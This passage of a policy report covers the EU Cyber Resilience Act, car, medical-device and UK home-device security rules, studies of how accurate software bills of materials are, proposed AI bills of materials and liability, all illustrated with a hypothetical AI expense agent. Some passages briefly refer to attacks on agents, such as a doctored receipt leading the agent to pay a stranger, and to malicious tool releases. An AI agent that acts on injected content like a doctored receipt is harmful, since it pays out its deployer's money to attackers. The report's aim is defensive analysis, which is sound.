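D's volunteers give their software away, so they are generally outside the Act, which covers software supplied commercially. A donation link on their website wouldn't change that. They would become manufacturers if they charged for the software or required users to provide personal data for purposes unrelated to security or compatibility.

B remains responsible for its whole product, including its copy of D, but it doesn't have to make D comply with the Act as a separate product. B must check D before using it, and if it finds a flaw in D, it must tell the volunteers and share any fix it has written. The volunteers don't have to accept the fix. If they have abandoned D, B doesn't have to report the flaw to them, but it still has to protect its own customers.

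The Act has an intermediate role, the open-source software steward, for organisations such as foundations that give lasting support to free software meant for commercial use but don't sell it. According to noze, stewards must have a documented cybersecurity policy, handle and disclose vulnerabilities, and cooperate with authorities. Authorities can't fine them. If a foundation took over D, it would have these duties, while an individual volunteer would have none.

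According to Orrick, a company that offers both a paid and a free version of its software is the manufacturer of the paid version and has only a steward's duties for the free one. Free software can still count as a commercial product if the company uses it to make money from other products or services. Microsoft's status for its free Agent Framework might depend on this rule, since Microsoft also sells cloud services on which people run agents.

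The Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, complains that the final guidance doesn't exempt organisations that give only incidental support, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy. A company that occasionally pays for a security review of D can't be sure whether it has become D's steward. Some companies might therefore stop helping, which would hurt the projects that need help most.

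### What industry objects to

Cloud companies worried that the Act would make them answer for their customers' products. DIGITALEUROPE's *Towards clear guidance for remote data processing under the CRA* (2025), from a trade association for technology companies, argued that a company shouldn't become a manufacturer merely because manufacturers use its cloud service. The guidance largely accepts this, treating the cloud company's standard service as a component on which the customer must do due diligence. In the expense example, B must do that work, but may have little power to make a large laboratory answer its questions.

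Banks object to doing the same work twice. In its comments on the draft, the German Banking Industry Committee (2026) described a significant overlap with the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), the EU's law on the resilience of financial firms' computer systems. DIGITALEUROPE had already asked the Commission to exclude back-end systems that such laws cover. The Commission didn't exempt banking apps, and law firm Noerr's *EU Commission sets out details of the Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) says the final guidance includes specific advice on classifying them. The draft's treatment of the ledger would spare banks much of the work they feared, and they could also reuse evidence from DORA compliance.

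The Center for Cybersecurity Policy makes a similar complaint about NIS2, which covers many of the cloud services that can also be part of a product. The two laws overlap but have different aims. A bank or cloud company could manage its own network well and still supply an app that accepts forged server responses. The stronger objection is that firms must document the same servers for two sets of authorities. The Commission has said it may issue further guidance on how the Cyber Resilience Act fits with DORA and the EU's AI Act.

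## What happened when cars, medical devices and home devices were regulated as connected products?

The main duties of the Cyber Resilience Act don't start until December 2027, so nobody can yet measure their effect on security. Makers of cars, medical devices and home devices have worked under comparable rules for longer. An authority can keep a car or a medical device off the market until its maker has shown that it is secure enough, and some carmakers dropped old models when this rule arrived. UK law requires much less of home devices, and the regulator checks them only after they go on sale. The figures on all three mostly count withdrawn products, documents and published policies, and don't measure whether attackers now succeed less often.

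### Cars

A carmaker needs type approval, an authority's permission to sell vehicles of a given design, before it can sell a new model in the EU. *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe, makes cybersecurity one of the conditions. The carmaker first needs a certificate for its cybersecurity management system, the procedures it uses to find and reduce risks and respond to attacks from development until after production. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, says the certificate lasts three years. The authority then reviews documents and tests for each vehicle type, and may approve only those types that meet the requirements. According to *UN R155 compliance*, a guide from the car-security company VicOne, the regulation has applied to all new vehicles in the EU since 7 July 2024 and to new vehicle types in Great Britain since 1 June 2026.

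Carmakers buy many of their electronic parts from other firms, but they can't transfer their responsibility to these suppliers. The UK's approval authority, the Vehicle Certification Agency, explains in *Cyber Security and Software Updating* that only the vehicle manufacturer can obtain approval. The manufacturer must show that it understands the risks its suppliers bring and passes security requirements on to them, for example in contracts. The authority therefore deals with one company, and a supplier that refuses the carmaker's terms risks losing the order.

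Some carmakers decided their older models weren't worth adapting. Porsche stopped selling the petrol Macan and the 718 Boxster and Cayman in the EU. BusinessLIVE (2024), a South African news site, reports that Porsche considered compliance too expensive and slow because it would have had to redevelop the cars' electrical architecture. DW, the German broadcaster, reports that Volkswagen also dropped the Up and Transporter T6.1, and that Audi, Renault and Smart planned to stop making older models.

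Press reports may have linked too many discontinued models to the regulation. Analysts at S&P Global Mobility examined nine of these models and confirmed the link for five: the three Porsches and Audi's R8 and TT. The two Volkswagens are not among the five, although the brand's chief, Thomas Schäfer, said they were dropped because compliance was expensive. It is hard to tell whether the regulation or their age ended these models, because a carmaker would soon have replaced models that old anyway. The analysts estimated that adapting an existing model costs more than $1 million, even for a small car with few features. Spread over 50,000 further sales, $1 million is $20 a car, but over 1,000 sales it is $1,000 a car. It is therefore sensible to drop a model that sells slowly or is near its end.

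The rule has force, since companies gave up sales because of it, but the withdrawals don't show that the withdrawn cars were easy to attack. Autocar's *Cybersecurity regulations* raises this question, and counts 70 vulnerabilities that a new car must be protected against. An old car with few connections could fail because it lacks a modern security design, yet still offer attackers fewer ways in than a new car with many wireless features. The rule also stops only new registrations, so the cars Porsche had already sold stayed on the road.

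Porsche planned to keep selling the petrol models in countries with looser rules, but Autocar expected most of the affected models to disappear from Britain as well, because carmakers build fewer cars for right-hand-drive markets. Hogg (2024), writing in Fortune, saw an opportunity for Chinese rivals such as BYD.

A carmaker's duties after it stops making a model are less clear. GlobalAutoRegs lists a paper before the UN's vehicle-regulation forum that raises the questions of what legal basis these duties continue on and which authority would enforce them, with Regulation 155 as one example. Cars often stay on the road long after production ends, so the answers will matter for a large share of the cars in use.

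### Medical devices

In 2022 the US Congress added section 524B to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act to cover "cyber devices", roughly medical devices with software that can connect to the internet. The law firm Hogan Lovells calls the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) reading of that term expansive. The maker must give the FDA reasonable assurance that "the device and related systems are cybersecure" and supply a software bill of materials. The FDA had published recommendations on device cybersecurity since 2014. Section 524B also lets it refuse to accept a submission that doesn't meet the requirements, according to *12 Reasons the FDA Rejects Medical Device Cybersecurity Submissions*, a guide by Blue Goat Cyber, a consultancy that prepares such submissions.

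The FDA's current cybersecurity guidance dates from February 2026 and replaces a June 2025 version (DLA Piper, 2026). The new text replaces references to an old quality management rule with references to its successor, which builds on the international standard ISO 13485 (Al-Faruque, 2026). The security advice itself seems to have changed little. The document makes recommendations on a device's design and labelling and on the paperwork that its maker submits (FDA, 2026). It doesn't mandate specific technical measures (Bloomberg Government, *FDA Cyber Guidance Sets Priorities for Medical Device Companies*).

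The FDA's guidance, republished by the consultancy Innolitics, defines a "medical device system" as the device together with the systems it connects to, such as hospital networks, other devices and update servers. The FDA's reasons include the WannaCry ransomware, which hit hospital systems and medical devices around the world, and a 2020 ransomware attack that forced a German hospital to send ambulances and patients elsewhere. Flaws in widely used third-party components have also affected many types of device at once.

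The pump's maker can secure its own update server, but the hospital runs the network, so the maker can only design a pump that withstands a badly run network and tell the hospital which protections the pump needs. In this review, the FDA can reject the pump but cannot control how the hospital sets up its computers.

Figures on delays come from the same consultancy, Blue Goat Cyber, which has an interest in making the process look difficult. When FDA reviewers find gaps, they send the maker a letter listing them. The firm says this letter stops the review clock and gives the maker 180 days to reply, and estimates that each letter on cybersecurity adds 8 to 12 weeks. Its *Top FDA Cybersecurity Deficiencies* (2026) analyses more than 30 of these letters. Reviewers raised problems with the software bill of materials in 90% of them. Makers had usually supplied this list of components, but it was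 not machine-readable, or it did not show whether each component was still supported and when that support would end.

This sample includes only submissions that drew a letter, so the 90% doesn't show how many submissions the FDA delays or refuses. The letters do show that reviewers read the documents closely. In one letter, they complained nine times that the maker had provided only a high-level description. Reviewers also rejected automated vulnerability scans that makers offered in place of penetration tests, so some of their demands concern how well the maker has tested its product by attacking it.

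A similar review could help with the expense agent. To list receipt reader D properly, builder B would have to find out whether the volunteers who maintain it still fix flaws. Asking the same about the Puppeteer server would have shown that its owners had abandoned it.

### Home devices in the UK

The UK's Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act has applied to internet-connected consumer products since 29 April 2024. The government's guidance page, *Regulations*, lists three security requirements for makers: they may not use universal default or easily guessable passwords, they must publish a way to report security problems, and they must state the minimum period for which the product will get security updates. Medical devices, smart meters, vehicles, most laptops and some other products are exempt, several because other rules cover them.

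A manufacturer declares its own compliance in a statement that accompanies the product. InterTradeIreland, a body that promotes trade between Ireland and Northern Ireland, confirms that the law requires no outside testing. Importers and retailers have duties too, and a firm that sells another company's device under its own brand counts as a manufacturer. The three requirements don't mention suppliers, so a camera manufacturer could meet them all without checking the security of the cloud service that stores its customers' videos.

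The best figures on the Act's effect come from the consultancy Copper Horse, which has counted since 2018 how many makers of popular connected products publish a vulnerability disclosure policy. These policies tell researchers how to report a flaw and what will happen next. *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Usage in Global Consumer IoT in 2025* (Panesar, Neve and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share was 9.7% in 2018, 24.0% in 2023, 35.6% in 2024 and 40.5% in 2025.

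Much of the jump after 2023 probably wasn't an effect of the Act. The share had fallen in 2023, from 27.1%, because the researchers added many makers to their list that year. In 2022, before the Act applied, they projected a share of just under 40% for 2025, almost exactly what they later found. The list covers makers from all over the world, some of which may not sell in Britain, so a UK law could have a strong effect there that hardly shows in the total.

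The Act appears to have had more effect on a narrower measure, the share of makers that have a policy and also tell researchers how long a reply or a fix should take, as the UK rules require. This share more than doubled between 2023 and 2024, to about 21%, and reached 27.7% in 2025. Some of the new policies mention the Act. The law may have changed what the policies contain more than it increased their number.

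Panesar and colleagues also checked the most popular brands at large retailers. Both years in the table came after the Act took effect.

| Retailers in | Brands with a policy, 2024 | Brands with a policy, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| UK | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| Five shops elsewhere in Europe | 61.4% | 77.3% |
| US | 45.3% | 77.8% |

The US figure rose most, although the US had no such law. This is partly because the researchers changed their method. In 2024 they looked at 29 brands at Walmart and 23 at Best Buy, but in 2025 they looked only at the top 15 at each shop, which leaves out obscure brands that seldom have a policy. They had already used that limit in the UK, so the British increase is easier to trust. Many large makers also sell in several countries and can use the same policy everywhere. Publishing a web page worldwide costs much less than rebuilding a car's electronics, which may be why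 UK rules could help American buyers while Porsche kept selling its old models abroad.

Publishing a policy for reporting security flaws doesn't ensure that a manufacturer responds to reports. HackerOne, a company that handles reports for manufacturers, tracks how often they meet its recommended response times. Peloton, which makes exercise bikes, met them for 11% of reports. The barbecue maker Weber, which seems to have adopted its policy because of laws like the UK's, met them for 33%. Some flaws take a long time to investigate, which may explain some of the delays, but some policies are also hard to find. The address that Tefal's product manuals give for its policy no longer works, and other firms have put theirs among legal notices, where a researcher might never look.

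Sometimes nobody can find a product's maker. On Walmart's website, the researchers found a vehicle tracker with no brand name and another connected product from a brand whose own website appeared to sell trousers. The UK Act partly deals with this by making importers and retailers responsible as well. Operators of marketplaces for agent tools, such as the one that listed the malicious Cursor extension, are in a similar position to retailers.

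### Enforcement in the UK, and a voluntary label in the US

The UK's product regulator, the Office for Product Safety and Standards, assessed more than 100 connected products in 2025/26 and checked over 200 disclosure policies. It said its aim was "building evidence for future enforcement" and did not report how many products passed. It can order a company to comply, stop selling a product or recall it, and ignoring such an order is an offence.

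OPSS doesn't seem to have used these powers publicly. Its list of formal actions for the Act's first months, to September 2024, has no heading for connected products. Its list for April to September 2025 includes actions over glass, plywood, toys and baby products, but none under this Act. In the next six months, OPSS stopped sales of an Ethernet cable, but only because of its fire rating. The lists may be incomplete, and OPSS says it helps firms to correct faults, so some companies may have complied without a formal order. It does block sales in other fields. In the same year, it inspected 28 makers of heat-soaked glass without warning and served nine notices prohibiting supply.

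The US has chosen a voluntary label for home devices, the US Cyber Trust Mark, under a programme of the Federal Communications Commission. The programme would require makers to give researchers a way to contact them, according to Panesar and colleagues, but their January 2026 report still listed it as upcoming, so it can't explain much of the rise among brands in American shops. They also found that 44 of 48 makers of business equipment had a disclosure policy, even though the UK Act covers only consumer products. This suggests that pressure from customers can sometimes achieve as much as a law.

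### Better paperwork or better security?

None of these figures shows how often attackers broke into cars, pumps or thermostats before and after the rules changed. A fairer test could track the share of thermostats that attackers take over each year and compare brands sold in Britain with similar brands sold only elsewhere. Researchers count disclosure policies instead because anyone can check a company's website for one. Panesar and colleagues treat a missing policy as a warning sign about the company. That seems reasonable, but a missing policy is only an indirect sign of how secure the company's products are.

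The ban on default passwords is probably the part of the UK Act that prevents the most attacks, since anyone can try a password printed in a manual. OPSS checked for default passwords, but without a pass rate we can't tell how many devices have become safer. The FDA's demand for penetration tests is also likely to improve security directly, because a tester may find a flaw that the maker can fix before a patient uses the device. The end dates for support in a bill of materials can help a hospital plan if its staff read them, but they don't fix anything by themselves.

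The regulation changed which car models people could buy, but the withdrawals don't show whether the newer models are harder to attack.

### What the expense agent lacks

The table compares the three regimes with the expense agent as employer F would install it on its own servers once the Cyber Resilience Act fully applies.

| | Cars | Medical devices, US | Home devices, UK | Expense agent, EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
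| Who answers for the product | Carmaker | Device maker | Maker, importer and retailer | Mainly B |
| Duty towards outside parts | Manage suppliers' risks, including by contract | Plan for connected networks, devices and servers | None in the three requirements | Check them and protect the product against them |
| Check before sale | Approval authority | FDA | Maker's own statement | Usually B's own assessment |
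| Power to stop sales | Before and after sale | Before and after sale | After sale | After sale |

B is an accountable maker, but it has less influence over its suppliers than Porsche has. A carmaker can choose another supplier or write security terms into a large order. B has little power over a large laboratory like A, and D's volunteers have no contract with B. F may choose mail company C and payment company E, so B might not know which mail and payment companies its agent will use. B is more like the pump maker, which can't run the hospital's network and has to build a pump that copes with it.

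Nobody outside B has to approve the agent before F buys it. An authority could in principle review it as the FDA reviews a pump, by asking for penetration tests and a full list of components. The expense agent would suit such a review fairly well, because it has one job and a few connections that B can describe in advance. A general office assistant would be much harder to review, because its users can connect new tools at any time. The hosted version of B's agent wouldn't even need the self-assessment in the table, because the Cyber Resilience Act generally doesn't apply to it.

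The biggest difference is who decides when the product changes. Cars can change after approval, and Regulation 155 has a procedure for modifying an approved type. The carmaker normally decides when to change a part or send out new software, so it knows when to go back to the authority. But B doesn't decide when A's model or E's payment API changes.

B could narrow this gap by fixing the version of D, paying A for a model version that stays the same for a stated period, and repeating its tests before moving to a new one. An authority could also copy the two-stage approval used for carmakers, giving B a long-lasting certificate for how it manages changes and approving each version of the agent separately. The certificate would remain valid after an update, but F would still need the separate approval to know whether the agent it is running pays a doctored receipt.

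## How much of the environment can a software bill of materials show?

With a complete software bill of materials (SBOM), employer F could find out within minutes whether the expense agent contains a library newly found to be dangerous. But an ordinary SBOM covers only the software that builder B ships. It leaves out laboratory A's model, the mail and payment services, and the permissions F has granted. Even its list of B's software is often incomplete, because the programs that generate SBOMs differ in what they include.

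### How companies make and use an SBOM

Programmers build on packages written by other people, and those packages depend on further packages. The packages a program uses directly are its top-level dependencies, and those that come with other packages are its transitive dependencies. *Beyond Compliance* (Bhuiyan, Besbes and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 1,143 dependencies in popular JavaScript projects, more than 1,000 of them transitive.

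An SBOM lists each component's name, version and supplier, its links to other components, and an identifier that a computer can look up. For example, "pkg:pypi/setuptools@77.0.3" identifies version 77.0.3 of the setuptools package on PyPI, Python's package registry. According to CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), guidance from the US cybersecurity agency and 17 partner agencies, the two widely used formats are SPDX and CycloneDX. The Linux Foundation hosts SPDX, and the OWASP Foundation, a software security organisation, hosts CycloneDX.

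Companies usually produce a software bill of materials with a program called a generator. Some generators read a project file, which names the top-level dependencies and may allow a range of versions, such as 1.2.1 to 1.5.3. A lock file is a better source because it records the exact version of every dependency, including transitive ones.

A scanner then sends the identifiers to a database of known vulnerabilities and reports any matches. Including the version number narrows the results. When Bhuiyan and colleagues looked up setuptools 77.0.3, the database returned two vulnerabilities. Without a version number it returned six, and the owner would have had to work out which applied. A company can also keep its SBOMs and search them when someone announces a new flaw.

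A match doesn't always mean danger, because a program may never run the faulty part of a library. A supplier can publish a "not affected" statement for its product in a format called Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX). Zhou, Dacier and Konstantinou (2025), in *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management*, point out that VEX only communicates this conclusion. Somebody at the supplier still has to do the analysis, and the customer has to trust it. The volunteers who maintain receipt reader D would probably not do this analysis for free, so B would have to do it.

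### From the 2021 order to the Cyber Resilience Act

In May 2021, five months after SolarWinds disclosed the attack on Orion, a US executive order brought SBOMs into the guidance for federal software purchases. In July the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, published the minimum elements of an SBOM. They included seven data fields: supplier, component name, version, other identifiers, dependency relationship, author of the SBOM, and time of creation.

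The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how federal agencies carry out the president's policies, went further in 2022. It told agencies to collect a signed form from each software supplier attesting that the supplier followed certain secure development practices. The form did not cover what the supplier's product contained, but each agency could decide whether to ask for an SBOM too.

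OMB withdrew the requirement on 23 January 2026 in memorandum M-26-05, *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026), criticising the old rules as "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes". Agencies must still keep a complete inventory of their software and hardware and write their own assurance policies. They may continue to use the form and may contractually require suppliers to provide a current SBOM on request. For a cloud platform, such a contract should ask for an SBOM of the environment in which the software runs. Agencies no longer share a single rule, but this changes little for SBOMs, because each agency could already decide whether to require them.

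Before the withdrawal, the Trump administration had already dropped a plan to write the form into the general rules for federal purchasing, according to Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026), a law firm's note to clients. Some in the industry disagreed about the burden. Lipner, writing as head of SAFECode, an industry group for software security, didn't find the attestation especially burdensome. In *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation*, he writes that SAFECode members' main concern was that the form covered too few of the practices NIST recommends.

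CISA and its partners published their revised minimum elements for a software bill of materials (SBOM) on 29 July 2026. The list has grown from seven data fields to 17. The new fields include the component's licence, the name of the tool that made the SBOM, and a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Authors must also say whether a missing detail is unknown or withheld. Under the 2021 version they had to list only top-level dependencies, but they must now list all dependencies. CISA wants customers to be able to conclude that a flaw in a component doesn't affect them if the SBOM doesn't list that component.

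The EU's Cyber Resilience Act makes an SBOM compulsory from 11 December 2027 but requires less detail. The list must cover "at the very least" the top-level dependencies. The manufacturer keeps it with the product's technical documentation, which authorities can ask to see, but doesn't have to give it to customers. B could therefore comply with a list that names D and none of the libraries D relies on, and F might never receive the list.

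### Counting adoption

SBOM tools and rules are easier to count than companies that use SBOMs. *Mind the Gap* (Prado, Boinot and colleagues, 2026) reports 288 entries in CycloneDX's tool catalogue. A tracker cited in *Driving AI Transparency* (Friedman and Leiserson, 2026) listed 88 SBOM standards and regulations in June 2026. These figures show that suppliers and governments expect demand, but a company may generate an SBOM for a contract that no customer ever opens.

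Anyone can now get an SBOM for much open-source software, because GitHub generates one for any repository whose owner has left its dependency graph switched on. Bhuiyan and colleagues collected 10,000 SBOMs this way. Lock files, a good source of data for SBOMs, are scarcer. Zhou and colleagues examined 2,414 repositories in four languages and found a lock file in the main folder of 741 (31%). The share was 47% for Rust but only 9% for Python, a popular language for building AI agents, and the Python figure covers only projects that use the Poetry package manager. Some library authors leave lock files out on purpose so that programs using the library can choose dependency versions themselves.

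Among projects that lacked a lock file, Zhou and colleagues could create one for 96% of those in Rust and 19% of those in Python, though other Python tools might have done better. A lock file created later records the versions available on that day, which may differ from the ones the programmer shipped.

### Generators that disagree

Prado and colleagues tested three software bill of materials (SBOM) generators, Syft, Trivy and cdxgen, on 2,050 JavaScript and 1,276 Rust projects. They created a fresh lock file for each project, gave the same files to all three generators, and counted how many of the listed packages appeared in each SBOM. On JavaScript, cdxgen found 98.72% of the packages on average, Syft 43.78% and Trivy 32.71%. On Rust, cdxgen found 99.34%, Syft 100% and Trivy 83.85%.

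Most of the JavaScript gap comes from packages that programmers use only during development, such as testing tools. Trivy leaves these out by default, though a bug lets some through. Syft leaves them out for some package managers and includes them for others. In one project, Syft listed all 2,249 packages needed to run the program and none of the 4,930 needed only for development.

Leaving them out is defensible if F wants to know what runs on its server. But an attacker who compromises a testing tool could reach B's build system, so B needs the longer list. Prado and colleagues suggest that generators include everything and label each component's role, so that readers can filter the list. Readers of today's SBOMs often can't tell which choice the generator made.

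Some omissions are accidental. The version of cdxgen that Prado and colleagues tested skips any folder named "examples". It also infers components from text that looks like a version number, and has turned a source code comment into a package called "for", version "license". When Prado and colleagues removed the lock files, Syft and Trivy returned empty SBOMs, so a failed scan can look like a scan of a program with no dependencies.

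Bhuiyan and colleagues checked accuracy differently, on 600 repositories. For Python and Java, they used each language's own tools to determine each project's dependencies, and for JavaScript they read the lock files. The table gives the average share of the real components that each generator found.

| Generator | Python | Java | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 57.3% | 38.2% | 86.7% |
| Microsoft SBOM Tool | 66.4% | 98.4% | 80.3% |
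| Trivy | 32.3% | 54.9% | 26.5% |
| Syft | 34.1% | 36.9% | 40.0% |

The JavaScript results for Syft and Trivy are close to those of Prado and colleagues, which makes both studies more credible. GitHub's tool listed more Python components than Microsoft's, but on average only about a third of its entries matched a real component. If B wrote its agent in Python, none of the four generators could be relied on to find even 70% of its components.

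SBOMs can also lack required fields. None of the 10,000 GitHub SBOMs met the 2021 minimum, because none named a supplier. Syft, Trivy and cdxgen never filled in that field either. A supplier's name could help a buyer notice an impostor, such as the fake cryptocurrency tools that attackers put on GitHub. CISA has renamed the field "component producer" because people disagreed about whether a distributor counts as a supplier, but generators will still need a source for the name.

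Software installed by hand is even harder to find. *Software Dark Matter* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 3,500 container images, which bundle a program with everything it needs to run. It found that 51% of the images held at least one manually installed package, and that well-known generators missed between 30% and 70% of those packages.

In its revision, CISA dropped the 2021 document's advice to tolerate mistakes in SBOMs, reasoning that recipients can now expect accurate data. The two 2026 studies suggest that this expectation is too optimistic for JavaScript and Python. CISA's minimum elements also don't include checks of accuracy and completeness, although the agency suggests that customers use other tools to look for unlisted components.

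### From a list to an alarm

Generators can be much more accurate when they are given lock files. Zhou and colleagues gave Syft and Trivy lock files for Python, Rust, Ruby and PHP projects, and the two tools produced identical lists that matched the lock files completely. They left out JavaScript because both tools returned empty lists for its most common lock file. Prado and colleagues found a score of only 83.85% for Trivy on Rust, perhaps because the two teams used different releases.

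Zhou and colleagues then checked whether accurate lists lead to accurate warnings. They chose 16 repositories, most of which had a typical number of reported flaws for their programming language, and ran two scanners on the SBOMs. The scanners reported 113 vulnerabilities. The researchers read the source code by hand and could confirm nine, so 92% of the alarms were false. Usually the project contained a vulnerable version of a library but never used the vulnerable part. Checking which functions each program calls removed 61.9% of the false alarms.

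Sixteen repositories are too few to estimate the false-alarm rate precisely, and an unused function could be used after the next update. But the same false alarms can occur in other repositories, because scanners compare version numbers and don't check how a program uses a library. If F's staff had to investigate a dozen warnings for each real one, they might start to ignore them, as Target's security team ignored urgent alerts in 2013.

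Before this work, researchers had mostly attributed disagreements between scanners to the scanners themselves. An older comparison that *Software Dark Matter* cites found that nine tools reported between 17 and 332 vulnerable dependencies in the same application. *Software Bill of Materials in Software Supply Chain Security* (2025), a literature review, describes large differences between Trivy and another scanner, Grype, on the same artifacts. Those two scanners agreed almost perfectly when Zhou and colleagues gave them accurate SBOMs. More accurate SBOMs would therefore remove much of the disagreement, but scanners that agree can still be wrong about whether a flaw matters.

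### Log4Shell and XZ Utils

Log4j is a free Java library that programs use to keep logs. In December 2021 its maintainers disclosed a flaw, known as Log4Shell. If a program logged a certain line of text, Log4j would fetch code from an address in that line and run it. An attacker could put the line into anything a program might log, such as a username. Fixing one copy was fairly simple, but many companies didn't know which of their programs contained Log4j, because it had often come in as a dependency of another library. One US cabinet department spent 33,000 hours on its response, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board, the government panel that investigated the flaw.

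Complete SBOMs would have reduced that search to a database query, but incomplete ones might have missed Log4j. The Cyber Resilience Act requires only a list of top-level dependencies, which would leave out a copy that another library had brought in. The choice of generator would matter too, since Microsoft's tool found nearly all the Java components in the test by Bhuiyan and colleagues and GitHub's found 38%. The list also needs exact names, because the flaw was in log4j-core and a program that used only log4j-api was safe.

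XZ Utils is a set of free compression programs that most versions of Linux include. A contributor using the name Jia Tan spent over two years winning the maintainer's trust and gained the right to publish releases. Versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1, released in February and March 2024, contained a hidden back door that could let the attacker run commands on some Linux machines. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the back door on or shortly before 29 March, after noticing that remote logins to a test machine took about half a second longer than usual.

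An SBOM made in early March 2024 would have listed XZ Utils 5.6.0 correctly, and a scanner would have found nothing wrong with it because no database yet contained the backdoor. Checking its hash wouldn't have helped, since the official release was itself malicious. The information that mattered was who had the right to publish the component and how long they had had it, which none of CISA's 17 fields records.

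After Freund's announcement, an SBOM could help again by showing which machines had the two bad versions, but this depended on the stage at which it was generated. OpenSSH, the program that handles remote logins, doesn't use XZ Utils. Some Linux distributions had modified OpenSSH to load another library, which in turn loaded the compression code. An SBOM made from OpenSSH's original source code would not have mentioned XZ Utils, while one made from the distribution's finished version could have included it. CISA's new field for the stage at which an SBOM was generated should help readers notice this difference.

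The malicious releases of postmark-mcp and Microsoft Agent Framework resemble the XZ case. An SBOM would have listed each malicious version as an ordinary component until somebody exposed it, and would then have helped victims find their copies.

### An inventory of the expense agent

Suppose B generates an SBOM for the version of the agent that F installs on its own servers. The table shows what F would probably find in the SBOM.

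| Part of the agent | In an ordinary SBOM? | What F would still not know |
|---|---|---|
| B's code and its libraries | Yes, if the generator finds them | Usually the libraries' suppliers |
| B's standing instructions | Rarely, as they aren't a package | What B has told the model to do |
| Receipt reader D | Only if B declares it as a dependency | Whether the volunteers still maintain it |
| D's tool description | No | The text from which the model learns what D does |
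| A's model | No, only the library B uses to contact A | Which model version answers the requests |
| Mail company C and payment company E | No, at most the libraries B uses to contact them | What data the agent sends them |
| Access tokens | No | What each token permits |
| Payroll list and €200 limit | No, they are F's own settings | Nothing, but B and an outside examiner wouldn't see them |

The gaps arise because SBOM generators look for packages, and a remote service isn't a package. D may also be missing, like the deprecated MCP servers that coding agents started without listing them. CISA's definition of a component is broad enough to include AI systems and online services, so B could add A, C and E by hand. CISA admits that online services are difficult to cover because they change so often that a new SBOM for every change might overwhelm both the supplier and the customer.

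Several of the attacks on agents in 2025 and 2026 involved parts of the environment that a software bill of materials (SBOM) does not cover. Mittwald's MCP server ran on Mittwald's computers, and the Drift tokens were in Salesloft's cloud environment, so an SBOM of a customer's own software would have listed neither.

Filling in the whole table would take contributions from A, B and F. B knows which model it requests and what the tool descriptions contained when it tested them. F knows the settings and which permissions it granted. Only A knows whether it has changed the model without changing the model's name. B can't finish its part before F installs the agent.

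### Inventories for AI systems and agents

Governments and researchers have proposed longer lists, often called AI bills of materials (AIBOMs). The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published one on 12 May. It adds about 50 elements in seven groups, covering the SBOM document, the system, its models, its datasets, its infrastructure, its security and its performance.

Several elements would fill gaps in the table. The model entry includes a version, a producer and a hash of the model's file. The system entry describes data flows, including the APIs of external services, and another entry lists the system's tools. B could enter A, C, D and E under these headings. But B has never had A's model file, so it would have to mark the hash as unknown, and F would have to trust the version name that A provides.

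The list covers permissions much more loosely. It mentions access controls only as an example of a security measure, so B could write "role-based access" and leave out that the agent can pay €200 without asking anyone. The group also considered an element for how much the system decides on its own, which it thought could help in judging the damage from a compromise. It left the element out, partly because countries may deal with autonomy in other ways, such as safety rules. For the expense agent, that element would have been one of the most useful entries.

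The G7 list is voluntary. Friedman and Leiserson, of the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, argue that it is too open-ended to serve as a minimum, because companies could interpret entries such as "security controls" very differently. They want a shorter list that companies can fill in consistently now, combined with a full SBOM that includes the software connecting an agent to its tools. Friedman led the US government's earlier work on SBOMs, so he has a stake in the approach, but the supplier field is good evidence for his concern. Governments asked for it in 2021, and common SBOM generators still leave it empty five years later.

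*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) outlines an "Agent Bill of Materials" that adds model weights, standing instructions, stored memory and MCP servers to a software bill of materials. Its sample entry for a file server lists the server's name, version and hash, and its permissions to read one folder and write to another. A similar entry for D could state that D may read only the folder of receipts, but F would still have to enforce this limit on its own machine.

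*MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026) proposes recording each tool's name, description and inputs alongside the installed package, because they influence which tools the agent calls and how, and noting which inputs are risky. If D's next release kept the same code but described the tool as also "approving" receipts, this inventory would show the changed description, while an SBOM would show only a new version number.

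Other projects try to collect the information automatically. *SBOMs into Agentic AIBOMs* (2026) uses AI agents to discover what a program loads while it runs and to judge whether a known flaw is exploitable there. This could find components that a lock file doesn't list, but F would depend on one set of agents to describe another. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) extends CycloneDX for secure research facilities and records a hash of the model file. This suits facilities that hold the model themselves, but F does not hold its model.

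There is little evidence that companies use these inventories yet. Friedman and Leiserson call implementation "nascent". They know of at least two open-source projects that create AI inventories, several companies that sell them, and more than one major contractor that claims to keep them internally, possibly in anticipation of government requirements. The "Agent Bill of Materials" is still a concept without a working prototype.

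## Who can the law hold responsible for parts the developer does not control?

EU law mostly makes the builder that assembled an agent responsible for repairing its parts and paying when one fails. If the expense agent destroys an employee's private files, builder B will have to pay, even if the fault lies in laboratory A's model. If a doctored receipt causes the agent to send €84 to a stranger, EU product liability law doesn't cover that kind of financial loss. Contracts usually decide who bears it, and they tend to leave it with employer F.

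### The cheapest avoider

Guido Calabresi, a law professor at Yale, argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that accident law should keep the combined cost of accidents and their prevention low. One way is to make the party that can avoid an accident most cheaply pay for it, even if that party did nothing wrong. This "cheapest cost avoider" then has a reason to prevent the accident whenever prevention costs less than the harm.

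Suppose a tool has a flaw that its provider can fix for €20,000. The 500 deployers that use the tool could instead each guard against the flaw for €2,000, or €1 million in total. Each deployer has a 1% chance of losing €30,000 through the flaw, an expected loss of €300.

If deployers bear their own losses, none of them will spend €2,000 to avoid an expected loss of €300. The provider may not fix the flaw either, because it loses nothing, so the 500 deployers can expect to lose €150,000 in total. If the provider must cover the losses, it will spend €20,000 to avoid paying €150,000, and it can recover the cost by charging each customer €40 more.

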